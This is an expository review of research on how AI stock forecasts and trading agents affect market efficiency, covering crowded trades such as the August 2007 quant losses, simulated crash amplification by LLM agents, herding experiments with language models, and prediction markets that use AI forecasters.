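Newer tests make forecasts before the outcome is known, or at least hide the outcome from the researcher. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had a language model search the web every trading day from April 2025 and score each share in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large American companies. The 20 highest-scoring shares gained about 50% over nine months, while the index gained 26%. After adjusting for common sources of risk, the gain was 0.184% a day, and trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of it.

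This is the strongest evidence that a profit remains, but it is fragile. The excess return was about 2.5 times its standard error, which is moderate for nine months of data. The return shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more than the top 20 shares, and the lowest-ranked shares did no worse than the market.

Results were weaker in a stricter test. Dehkordi (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, trained a model on 2024 and 2025 news about S&P 500 companies, fixed the analysis plan in advance, and hid the results for January to July 2026 until the end. The correlation between the model's daily forecasts and later returns was 0.055 and 0.065 in two trial quarters, but only 0.020 in the hidden period. Forecasts from three commercial models correlated with the overnight price move, at 0.074 to 0.077, but not with the move after the opening. None of Dehkordi's preregistered strategies made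 a convincing profit after costs.

Dehkordi's result resembles what Lopez-Lira and Tang found for big companies, whose shares already showed no drift after bad news. It may therefore reflect the makeup of the S&P 500 more than any recent change. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) covers 3,452 companies and reports that a strategy based on Meta's LLaMA-3 still made money after costs of 0.05%, using only news published after the model was trained. If smaller companies account for the difference, forecasts have kept their value for the companies whose shares are hardest to trade on them.

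AI agents that make their own trading decisions have mostly done no better than the market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) replayed past news to agents as if it were live. Runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 8.5% to 9.4%, but nearly all of that came from exposure to the market's general rise. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested whether agents could spot large companies whose shares had fallen too far after bad news. An agent based on Gemini bought after 96% of the falls, and no agent's choices did better than buying after every fall.

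*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), a live evaluation, concludes that language models can beat the market, but not reliably on their own. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found that models' scores fell substantially over three successive test periods ending in June 2026, while a simple rule that follows recent price trends kept its score. The models also predicted a rise in 69–76% of cases, although only 51% of the shares rose. Traders copying the predictions could explain the falling scores, but the earlier scores could also have been inflated because some of those outcomes were in the models' training data.

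### The same decay with different prices

Even a clear decay in profits can't show whether prices have become better or worse. Suppose a share is worth $105. Researchers have found private news worth $2, and tonight the company will publish news worth $3. The table shows the price in four cases.

| Case | Before the news | At the opening | Two days later | Profit from following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
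| Few people follow the AI | $102 | $104 | $105 | $1 |
| Many follow it, and research continues | $102 | $105 | $105 | $0 |
| Many follow it, and research stops | $100 | $103 | $103 | $0 |
| Many follow it, and it overrates the news by $2 | $102 | $107 | $107 | $0 |

The profit disappears in the last three cases, but the price is right in only one of them. A researcher who looked only at returns over those two days could not tell the three cases apart.

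If traders are simply reading the news faster, the jump at the opening should grow by as much as the later drift shrinks. The gain would be small, because in the data from Lopez-Lira and Tang about 85% of the move had come by the opening. Removing all the drift would bring the remaining 15% forward by a day or two. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) warns that a simple reading of the drift after news can mislead, and uses a placebo test to measure when the price moves.

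If research has stopped, the price should be less accurate before the news. In the third case, it starts at $100 because nobody has found the $2 of private news. Economists can check this as Weller did, by comparing how much prices move before earnings announcements with how much they move at the announcements. Data on investors' research spending would also help, since prices could move less beforehand simply because there was less to discover.

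If the AI has overrated the news, the price will fall from $107 to $105 when the company publishes its next accounts. A test would therefore need to follow prices for months after the news, and compare companies whose investors use AI heavily with similar companies whose investors don't. It would also need to check that the change began when the AI became available. The decline in GPT-4's Sharpe ratio is hard to interpret on this point.

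Dehkordi's overnight result has the same ambiguity. The commercial models agreed with the opening price, as we would expect if traders had read the news correctly by then, or if many of them had asked similar models and made the same mistake. The models couldn't distinguish a price that had moved too far from one that hadn't moved far enough, so their agreement with the market is no evidence that either the models or the market was right.

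## What happens when many funds hold the same trades

The profit from a popular forecast disappears once enough people have traded on it, but they still hold the shares. A position that many investors hold for the same reason is called a crowded trade, and they may all have to sell at once. *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (Stein, 2009) describes two dangers. Traders can push a price too far because they don't know how many others are making the same trade, and those who trade with borrowed money can force each other to sell.

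### Buying without knowing who else is buying

Suppose an AI model rates the garden-tool maker's shares a "buy", and shares with that rating have usually gone on to rise by $6. The funds that follow the rating have no valuation of their own. Each expects 20 funds to act on it, so each buys enough to raise the price by 30 cents. If 20 funds do buy, the price rises by $6 and is right. If 30 buy, it rises by $9, which is $3 too much, and if only 10 buy, it rises by $3, which is $3 too little:

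error = $6 × (actual number of funds / expected number − 1)

If 10 and 30 funds are equally likely, the price is right on average but $3 off every time.

A fund that had valued the shares at $106 would stop buying at $106, however many others had bought. Stein calls strategies without such a stopping point "unanchored". Buying recent winners is the standard example, because a rising price is itself the reason to buy. A fund that sees the price rise can't tell whether other investors have good news or other funds are following the same rule. If it buys, it adds to the rise that attracts the next fund.

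A chatbot that recommends buying without giving a target price leaves its users with an unanchored strategy, one with no set price at which to stop buying. A target price would set that limit, though it could be wrong.

Copiers in the model market of *Shared Private Signal and Information Aggregation* could correct for crowding because they knew how many others had the forecast. Stein's traders don't know this, and professional funds are in much the same position. Wang (2025) observes in *Trading in Crowded Markets* that asset managers try to differ from one another but often build their portfolios on correlated signals.

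### Four days in August 2007

The best-known case of a crowded trade going wrong involved quantitative funds, which choose shares with computer models. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of shares they expected to do badly, so that moves in the whole market would roughly cancel out. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tried to reconstruct why several of the most successful of these funds suffered record losses in the same week.

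Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy on the prices of thousands of American shares. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The strategy normally profits when these moves reverse. It loses if somebody keeps selling the same shares for days, so a large loss suggests that somebody is selling off a big portfolio.

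As more money went into such strategies over the years, the simulated strategy's return before trading costs fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. The simulated strategy would have needed positions worth about nine times its capital, counting both purchases and short sales, to earn as much in 2007 as it had in 1998 with positions worth twice its capital. Many funds also built their portfolios with the same commercial software, which gave them similar holdings, much as a shared AI model might.

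| Date in August 2007 | Simulated strategy, without extra borrowing | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

Khandani and Lo think the losses began when a large fund or a bank's trading desk sold a market-neutral portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because it had lost money on mortgages and its lenders wanted cash. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned. It also had to buy back the shares it had sold short, which pushed up the prices of shares those funds were betting against. The similar funds lost money on both sets of positions, although the market as a whole was rising.

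Their losses led them to cut their positions too. They sold the same shares as the other funds and bought back the same shorts, which added to the other funds' losses. When the selling stopped, prices reversed much of their earlier moves. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% over the three bad days but only 0.43% over the whole week.

Borrowing turned moderate losses into severe ones. With positions nine times its capital, the strategy would have lost about 31% in three days. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday night would have missed half of Friday's rebound. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at leading quantitative funds, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

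Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because it rests on indirect evidence, but a comparison with August 1998 supports it. When Russia's default brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management that month, the same simulated strategy still made money on most days. By 2007, more funds held such portfolios alongside mortgage investments, with more money and more debt invested in them.

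In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to place the start of the selling earlier. They found signs of a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, traders who normally buy when others need to sell also pulled back, so each sale moved prices further. Khandani and Lo also found evidence that funds had begun selling these portfolios in July and continued until the end of the year.

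### What a price says when funds have to sell

On 8 August 2007, a share could fall sharply because several funds that owned it needed cash, even though nothing had changed at the company. Its price then mostly reflected who had to sell. Such pricing errors don't cancel out across companies, because the same funds are selling hundreds of shares for the same reason.

The price formula from the model market gives a rough idea of the damage. In the example where researchers and copiers traded equally strongly, informativeness was 0.73. If forced sales quadruple the variance of random supply, informativeness falls to 0.47. A lender who relied on the price that day would have learned much less than usual without realizing it.

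Most of that damage lasted only days, because the rebound brought prices back. Funds that buy too much in an unanchored trade can distort a price for longer. Nothing forces them to sell, so the error may remain until the company reports results that contradict it.

### Spotting a crowd from outside

Funds can't count their rivals directly, but they can look for signs of them in prices. If many funds buy and sell the same shares, those shares will tend to move together for reasons unrelated to their businesses. Dong Lou and Christopher Polk used this idea in *Comomentum* (2022). They measured how closely the returns of recent winners, and of recent losers, moved together after removing the effects of the market and other common sources of risk.

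When the correlation was low, winners kept doing well and held their gains, which suggests that traders were helping prices catch up with news. When it was high, the gains later reversed, which suggests that traders had pushed prices too far. Lou and Polk did not find the same reversal for strategies that buy shares priced cheaply relative to the company's accounts. This fits Stein's argument, since a cheap share becomes less attractive as its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to stop.

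Anyone could apply the same test to the shares that AI models recommend most often. It would need care, because those shares may belong to similar companies and move together for that reason.

Crowding may also be getting easier because institutions have fewer shares to choose from. Chincarini, Lazo Paz and Moneta (2023) report that the number of listed companies in their data fell from 5,756 in the late 1990s to 2,386 in 2020. They argue that investors in crowded shares face a higher risk of crashes and of being unable to sell, especially in well-known strategies that anyone can copy from published research.

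Funds that hold the same trades can also lose money slowly. In June and July 2025, quantitative stock funds lost money for several weeks, with no sharp drop like the three-day one in 2007. Goldman Sachs estimated the average loss at about 4%. Traders partly blamed a rally in low-quality shares that many of the funds had sold short. A slow loss is harder to trace to one seller, and it doesn't show what signals the funds were using.

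### Have AI users' portfolios become more alike?

The most direct test uses the shareholdings that large American investment managers must report to the regulator every quarter. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, compared the filings of managers with at least $500 million. Their similarity score is 0 when two managers own no shares in common and 1 when their portfolios are identical. Two managers who each put half their money in Apple and the other half in different companies would score 0.5.

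The similarity score averaged 0.089 in 2013–2016 and 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022. The overlap in managers' ten largest holdings rose from 37.7% to 51.9%. In the spring and summer of 2020, during the COVID-19 crisis, the similarity score reached 0.131.

These figures come from real filings, but it is hard to tell how much AI affected them. Meng and Chen begin their AI period in late 2016, when asset managers started to use deep learning, and end it in 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the data about investors who copy chatbots. Over the same years, a few technology companies came to make up a much larger share of the stock market, which would make portfolios more alike even if nobody traded.

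Meng and Chen tried to isolate the effect of AI by predicting which managers would adopt it, based on how much of each manager's portfolio was in the 50 most widely held shares before 2016. They acknowledge that managers who already liked the most popular shares might have become more alike without any AI. They ran several checks for this problem and describe the result as suggestive evidence of a causal effect.

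Meng and Chen also looked at how much returns varied within groups of managers. Among managers who didn't use AI, returns were 1.41 times as spread out in times of stress as in calm times. Among AI users the ratio was 1.08, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. If borrowing were the main problem, returns should spread out in a crisis, because funds cut their positions at different speeds. Meng and Chen take the steady spread among AI users as a sign that these managers make the same errors in good times and bad. The data are quarterly and cover only a few crises, so they can't settle whether that interpretation is right.

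Their estimate of how much AI could worsen a crash depends more on theory. In their model, a fall in prices feeds into the AI systems' next forecasts and causes a further fall. If each dollar of decline causes r dollars more, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They assumed that about 70% of institutions rely on AI, a figure they took from the rise in portfolio similarity. If index funds or large technology companies caused part of that rise, the estimate is too high. The intraday price moves they report for several crashes, including Japan's in August 2024, also come from the model rather than trading records.

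These results are easy to confuse with those of *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, by the same two researchers, which reports that portfolio similarity rose by 42% between 2013 and 2024. That figure comes from simulated portfolios, although one chart's caption credits the regulator's filings. The simulated score rose from 0.21 to 0.30 and was more than twice the real score throughout. The paper also simulates the fall in the spread of AI funds' returns, from 4.1% to 2.9% a month, and the price path that illustrates the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

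### Agents that sell because the price is falling

The 2007 losses spread because funds had borrowed. Someone who invests their own savings on a chatbot's advice has no lender demanding cash and can wait for prices to recover. But an AI agent that treats a falling price as a reason to sell might do so anyway.

Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 market situations, three times each, and asked whether it would buy, sell or hold. The model held 300 shares and saw recent prices and its own profit or loss. Much of the study concerns fake news, but half of the situations had no headline and so show how the models react to prices alone.

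Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek often sold after a sharp fall if it was already losing money on its shares. When the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and DeepSeek was down 3%, it sold in 89% of cases. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but when it was losing money it sold in up to a third of cases.

Wang and Saxena then built a market for one share whose true value stayed at $100. Some traders always bought below $100 and sold above it, and each AI agent made a decision every four minutes, following the behaviour measured for its model. When an agent decided to sell, it sold all its shares in one order. After ten minutes, an outside seller began selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without AI agents, the price fell by 2.6% and the market absorbed the sale.

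The price fell by at least 5% in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% of runs with 300. Those 300 agents held a total of 90,000 shares, fewer than the outside seller had sold. A group of 600 Gemini agents caused a crash that large in 58% of runs, while Luna agents made no difference.

A larger outside sale, similar in size to the 2010 crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. The share was worth $100 the whole time, so the extra fall was entirely mispricing.

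These agents had no estimate of what the share was worth, unlike the agents that made prices more accurate in the simulations by Ross and colleagues. The same kind of model can steady a price when it has such an estimate and destabilise it when it has only recent prices to go on.

The variety of agents mattered too. When Wang and Saxena mixed the three models, 400 agents deepened the large crash to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because the Luna agents held on to their shares. Giving copies of one model different roles had helped in the quiz experiments by Begin and colleagues, but here it could make matters worse. With a single set of instructions, 400 Luna agents never turned the smaller sale into a crash. When some of them were told to follow trends, they sold as the price fell, and the market crashed in every run.

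The results depend heavily on the simulation's design. When it included twice as many traders who buy below $100, the smaller sale lowered the price by only 2.2%, even with 400 DeepSeek agents. Wang and Saxena conclude that agents can amplify a small shock only in a thinly traded market. Each reaction was also measured from nine model answers, and redrawing those answers at random changed the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents caused a crash from 40% to 100%. Real investors who use agents would also hold many different shares, and brokers or customers may limit what the agents can sell. Spreading the sales over time makes a crash harder to trigger.

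### Crowding into AI companies

When commentators in late 2026 link AI to crowded trades, they often mean that many investors are betting on the AI industry, not that they are trading on similar AI forecasts. Martin (2026), in *Every investment portfolio looks like the same trade*, warns that portfolios have come to depend on a single bet that building AI infrastructure will pay off. Hoffman (2026), in *AI turns Wall Street into a herd*, describes financial firms joining the same AI deals, including a $500 billion group organised by the chip company Nvidia. Investors could make this bet based on their own research, and they could also use AI forecasts to crowd into an unrelated industry.

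The two kinds of crowding may overlap, since AI models tend to favour shares that have recently risen, which in recent years have often been those of AI companies. The models in Zhang's test, which covered mostly technology shares, leaned heavily towards buying, so people who followed their advice would have added to the bet on AI companies. But a list of holdings doesn't show whether an investor bought Nvidia on a chatbot's advice, through an index fund or after their own research.

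The same distinction applies to the sell-off in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, described investors as worried about how companies would finance AI projects, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. These are all reasons to think that AI companies are worth less, and investors could have sold because of them without advice from an AI model.

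The pattern also differs from August 2007, when market-neutral funds lost money on two days even as the S&P 500 rose, which pointed to forced selling by funds with similar portfolios. In November 2026 the whole index fell, as it would if investors had become more pessimistic about the technology industry. Crowding may still have made the fall steeper, particularly if some holders had borrowed to buy.

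Zhang's figures also suggest that chatbots were unlikely to be leading the selling, since the models still leaned towards buying after the market had fallen. Investors who followed their advice would have bought from sellers, which would have slowed the fall. But some agents may sell when they are losing money, as Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents did, whatever stock tip the same model would give.

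Order records could settle the question. Robinhood's customers give their AI agents a separate account, so the company could compare what the agents sold on 5 November with what customers sold by hand. Researchers without access to accounts could use Khandani and Lo's method, simulating a portfolio that follows the models' published advice and checking whether it lost much more that week than the fall in similar shares would explain.

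## Whether copying AI forecasts sets off herding cascades

In August 2007, losses forced similar funds to sell together. People can also follow each other by choice, because somebody who buys may know something they don't. An information cascade occurs when people rely so heavily on others' actions that they ignore their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a cascade can begin after only two people have acted. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently found that copying can make sense for each person and still leave the group worse off.

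### How a cascade starts

Suppose a private company sells stakes at a fixed price of $50. Each stake is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or nothing. Ruth, Omar, Tess and many others decide in turn whether to buy one. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier people did, but not the clues those people had.

If Ruth's clue is good, a stake is worth $70 to her and she buys. If it is bad, a stake is worth $30 and she refuses. So everyone can work out her clue from what she does.

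If she buys, Omar also buys when his clue is good. When his clue is bad, it cancels hers, so a stake is worth exactly $50 to him and he flips a coin to decide.

If Omar buys too, Tess can't tell whether he had a good clue or flipped a coin. If a stake is worth $100, the chance that he buys is 0.7 plus half of 0.3, or 0.85. If it is worth nothing, the chance is 0.3 plus half of 0.7, or 0.65. A bad clue of her own would cancel Ruth's good one, which leaves only Omar's purchase to go on:

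chance that the stake is worth $100 = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65) = 0.57

Tess therefore buys whether her clue is good or bad, so the next person learns nothing about her clue from her purchase. He faces the same choice she did and also buys, as does everyone after him. If Ruth and Omar both refuse, the same reasoning leads everyone after them to refuse. If they choose differently, their clues cancel out and Tess decides as if she were first.

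When a stake is really worth $100, the chance that Ruth and Omar both buy is 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595, and the chance that both refuse is 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. Otherwise the next two people repeat the process. The chance that the cascade ends up being right is therefore

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.75

If each person acting alone would be right 70% of the time, a quarter of cascades are wrong, so following the cascade is only five points more accurate than acting alone. Adding a thousand followers doesn't improve that accuracy, because their choices don't reveal their own clues. If 100 people pooled their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

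The order of the clues matters as much as their content. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, point out that everyone buys if the first four clues are good, good, bad and bad, but everyone refuses if the same clues come in the opposite order. Refusing when her clue is bad would cost Tess about $7 on average, but the people behind her would learn from her choice. If the first ten people all followed their own clues, the eleventh could combine those clues with her own and be right 92% of the time.

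Cascades also break easily, because everyone in one knows how little information it rests on. If someone arrives with a clue pointing against $100 that is right 80% of the time, she puts the chance of $100 at only 43% and refuses, and the others can learn from her refusal.

People also converge when they see other people's estimates rather than their purchases. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and had them answer each one five times. Some saw other people's answers between rounds. These students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but their group's average did not become more accurate.

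The harm is easy to miss because convergence can leave the average unchanged. If three people guess 80, 100 and 150 when the truth is 100, their average is 110. If they then move to 106, 110 and 114, the average is still 110 and their typical error is smaller. But the truth now lies outside their range, and someone who saw only the later guesses would think the group knew more than it did.

### Why a moving price usually stops it

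The company in the example never changes its price. On a stock exchange, dealers would raise the price to $70 after Ruth bought, because they know that only somebody with a good clue would have bought. If Omar has a bad clue, he still values the stake at $50, so he sells instead of flipping a coin.

| Purchases so far | Price | Value to a trader with a good clue | Value to a trader with a bad clue |
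|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $70 | $30 |
| 1 | $70 | $84 | $50 |
| 2 | $84 | $93 | $70 |
| 3 | $93 | $97 | $84 |

The price always lies between the two values, so traders with good clues buy, traders with bad clues sell, and every trade reveals a clue. Avery and Zemsky (1998) proved in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that herding cannot happen when traders are unsure only about the asset's value. The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so a trader gains nothing by copying them. Omar reasoned this way when he sold the garden-tool maker's shares at $106.

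Herding can return if people are also unsure whether there has been any news. In one version of the model, there is a 15% chance that news has changed the asset's value, and without news all orders are random. A trader with a clue knows that there is news, and that 95% of the other traders have clues too. The dealer doesn't know whether there is news, so gives each order only a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader.

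After two purchases, the dealer has raised the price from $50 to only $58. A trader whose own clue is unfavorable, but who gives the earlier purchases more weight than the dealer does, values the asset at $69 and buys. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because traders and dealers recognize that herding trades reveal little.

Mispricing becomes more likely when people also don't know how well informed the other traders are. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that poorly informed traders may think a run of purchases comes from experts when the buyers know as little as they do.

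If many investors copy AI forecasts, someone who sees 50 people buy a share may not be able to tell whether they each did their own research or asked the same chatbot. If she assumes they did their own research, she may ignore her own bad news and buy, and the next person will see 51 purchases. This is the most plausible way for AI copying to set off a true cascade, but it can happen only if the dealers who set prices make the same mistake or react too slowly.

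Fund managers also have a reputational reason to copy. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a 1990 model by the economists Scharfstein and Stein in which managers are unsure of their own ability. They copy whoever went first because a mistake that everyone makes looks like bad luck, not the incompetence that a lone mistake suggests. Using the same AI model as other funds could similarly protect a manager's reputation when its forecasts are wrong.

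### What people did in the laboratory

Laboratory markets can test these predictions directly, because the experimenters know which clue each trader received. Cipriani and Guarino (2005), in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, had students trade one after another with a dealer who adjusted the price after each trade. As the theory predicts, the students did not herd. But some still ignored their clues, either by not trading or by trading against the market.

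*Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2002) reports a similar internet experiment with more than 6,400 people, including 267 management consultants. A moving price again prevented herding, and people who traded against the market distorted prices.

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, then recruited 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. In groups of eight, the participants traded an asset worth 0 or 100, using clues that were right 70% of the time. Before each trade, they stated what they would do with a good clue and with a bad one. Anyone who gave the same answer twice was ignoring the clue. Each group played a simple market, in which everyone knew there was news, and an uncertain one, with the 15% chance described above.

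### AI agents in the same experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated the experiment with four language models in place of the professionals: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The AI figures below are averages across the four models.

| What the trader would do | People, simple market | AI, simple market | People, uncertain market | AI, uncertain market |
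|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the clue, good or bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one clue and not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the clue | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against the clue | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Traders who would make the same trade whatever their clue are herding only if that trade follows the majority of earlier trades. Hansen and Lee estimate that people herded in about 5% of decisions in the simple market and 6% in the uncertain one. The AI agents never herded, and when they ignored their clues in the simple market, they always traded against the majority.

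The averages combine models that behaved very differently. In the simple market, Llama followed its clue 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time and often did not trade.

The agents avoided herding mainly because they gave little weight to earlier trades. In one uncertain market, the price had reached 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good clue and 30 with a bad one, as if nobody had traded before. Hansen and Lee calculate that the correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was the better choice with either clue.

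Ignoring the crowd can also hide information. In the simple market, a trader who always values the asset at 70 or 30, depending on the clue, will sell at any price above 70. Because the trader would sell with either clue, the sale reveals no more about the clue than a herding purchase would.

When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding was profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in the uncertain market, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the game's currency. In simulations of 100 trades based on this behaviour, prices usually reached the true value faster than with people or with agents that hadn't been told this. Three quarters of the markets ended within 0.13 of the true value, but the worst was off by 99.99, almost the whole range. Hansen and Lee attribute such failures to cascades that began with wrong clues.

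Hansen and Lee first circulated the study in September 2025, and the 2026 versions still use the same four models, which are now old. Longer games, different personalities and other temperature settings did not make the agents herd much, but a newer model that took earlier trades into account would probably act more like the coached agents. Liu, who discussed the paper at a conference, noted that the human results are from before 2009 and that the finance professionals who help train AI models may have taught them not to herd. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which studies other simulated markets, warns that adding AI agents can produce such varied outcomes that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form.

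### Three things people call herding

"Herding" can mean drawing conclusions from others' trades, reacting alike to the same news, or following a common source. These behaviors can look the same to an observer, because in each case many people buy or sell together.

In a cascade, traders rely on what they infer from others' trades, so the price loses the private information of everyone who joins. Price movements limit how often this happens. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that giving AI agents different underlying models doesn't prevent cascades, because any agent with weak evidence may follow the crowd, but that having agents interact in independent settings helps.

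Bikhchandani and Sharma call it "spurious herding" when investors react alike to the same news. If interest rates rise, for example, shares become less attractive and many investors sell, whether or not they see anyone else selling. This loses no information, because the price ought to fall.

When many people follow the same source, the market can lose as much information as it would in a cascade, even if they never see each other trade. As in the earlier example of 100 people and one AI, each person may do better by copying a good forecast, but then their own information never reaches the price. If the people copying had no information of their own, as Paul didn't, the market loses nothing.

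Price changes don't stop people from copying an AI forecast unless they compare the forecast with the price. News may not stop them either. A cascade tends to break when better information arrives, because the people in it know they are relying on very little evidence. People who follow an AI may think its forecast rests on a lot of evidence, and they may ask the same AI what the news means.

Trading data would look much the same whether a thousand investors each worked out what a rise in interest rates means for a company or all asked one model and followed its answer. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that, even without AI, researchers can always tell deliberate copying from a common reaction, because so many things can affect an investment decision.

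The three can also combine. The AI models that Chen and colleagues tested favoured shares that had recently risen, so people who follow such a model are indirectly copying earlier buyers. If an AI reads the current price before it forecasts, its users may also count the price twice.

### What happens if every agent gets the same clue

Hansen and Lee's experiment measured only how agents respond to others' trades. Each trading agent received a separate clue, so the agents' information was independent, which it would not be if they shared an AI signal. Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI in the real world, since almost everything available to it is public.

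Suppose instead that eight agents in the simple market all get the same clue and follow it. Hansen and Lee's method would record no herding, but the clue would be wrong 30% of the time, and all eight would then trade in the wrong direction. If the asset was worthless in that case, they would all buy, and a dealer who thought the clues were independent would raise the price to 99.9. With independent clues, all eight would be wrong only about once in 15,000 times.

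Hansen and Lee acknowledge a limit of their experiment, in which each clue arrives already labelled as good or bad. They write that if investors use AI to decide whether news is good or bad, their signals may become more alike and their trading may become more correlated.

Using several models would reduce herding to the extent that their errors differ, but one model can still place a disproportionate share of the orders. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* describes simulated markets in which agents based on a Mistral model made up a third of the traders. Adding explanations to an announcement of layoffs raised the Mistral agents' share of the orders from 17.5% to 57.4%.

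One of Hansen and Lee's variations shows how agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. They changed the colours of the clues so that red meant good and green meant bad, the reverse of the Western market convention, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 then traded against its clue in every decision. Each agent had a separate clue and none followed the crowd, but a market of such agents would have pushed the price away from the truth. Claude 3.7 did not make this mistake.

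## Prediction markets when many traders use AI forecasters

In the herding experiments, a dealer changed the price after every order. Some prediction markets set prices with a formula instead, so anyone can calculate exactly how much a trade based on a copied forecast moves the price.

The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the 2000s. A program stands ready to sell "yes" and "no" contracts at any time, and each contract pays $1 if its side wins. The program counts the contracts it has sold, q_Y and q_N, and calculates

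C = b × ln(e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b))

A trader pays the change in C that the purchase causes. The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price, and the price of a little more "yes" is

price = e^(q_Y/b) / (e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b))

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is $0.50. Ruth gets an AI forecast of a 70% chance that the event will happen. She buys until the price reaches $0.70, because up to that point each contract costs less than she expects it to pay. This takes about 85 contracts and costs her about $51, or 60 cents each. She will gain $34 if the event happens and lose $51 if it doesn't, so she expects to make about $8.

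Omar then asks the same AI and also gets a forecast of 70%. If he realises that the price already reflects this forecast, he has no reason to trade, so the forecast affects the price only once, however many people hold it.

But Omar may think that someone else reached 70% through separate research. He then multiplies the 7-to-3 odds by themselves, which gives 49 to 9, or an 84% chance. He buys another 85 contracts for $66 and pushes the price to $0.84. If the AI's 70% forecast was right, he should expect to lose almost $7. If Tess makes the same mistake after him, the price goes to $0.93.

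If Ruth and Omar had each found a separate clue that was right 70% of the time, $0.84 would be the correct price. The trades and prices would be the same in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell whether the market had combined two pieces of evidence or counted one twice.

Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, match buyers with sellers instead of using this formula. The amounts would differ there, but traders can double-count a forecast in the same way.

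### How accurate the forecasters are

During 2026, the best AI forecasting systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the test no longer showed a clear difference in accuracy between the leading systems and the superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time.

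The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for people and machines having answered different questions. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

The forecasting site Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions at the same time. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. A negative score means that the professionals did better than the bots. The ten best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), they scored −0.26 in the summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The four highest-ranked individual forecasters were still human.

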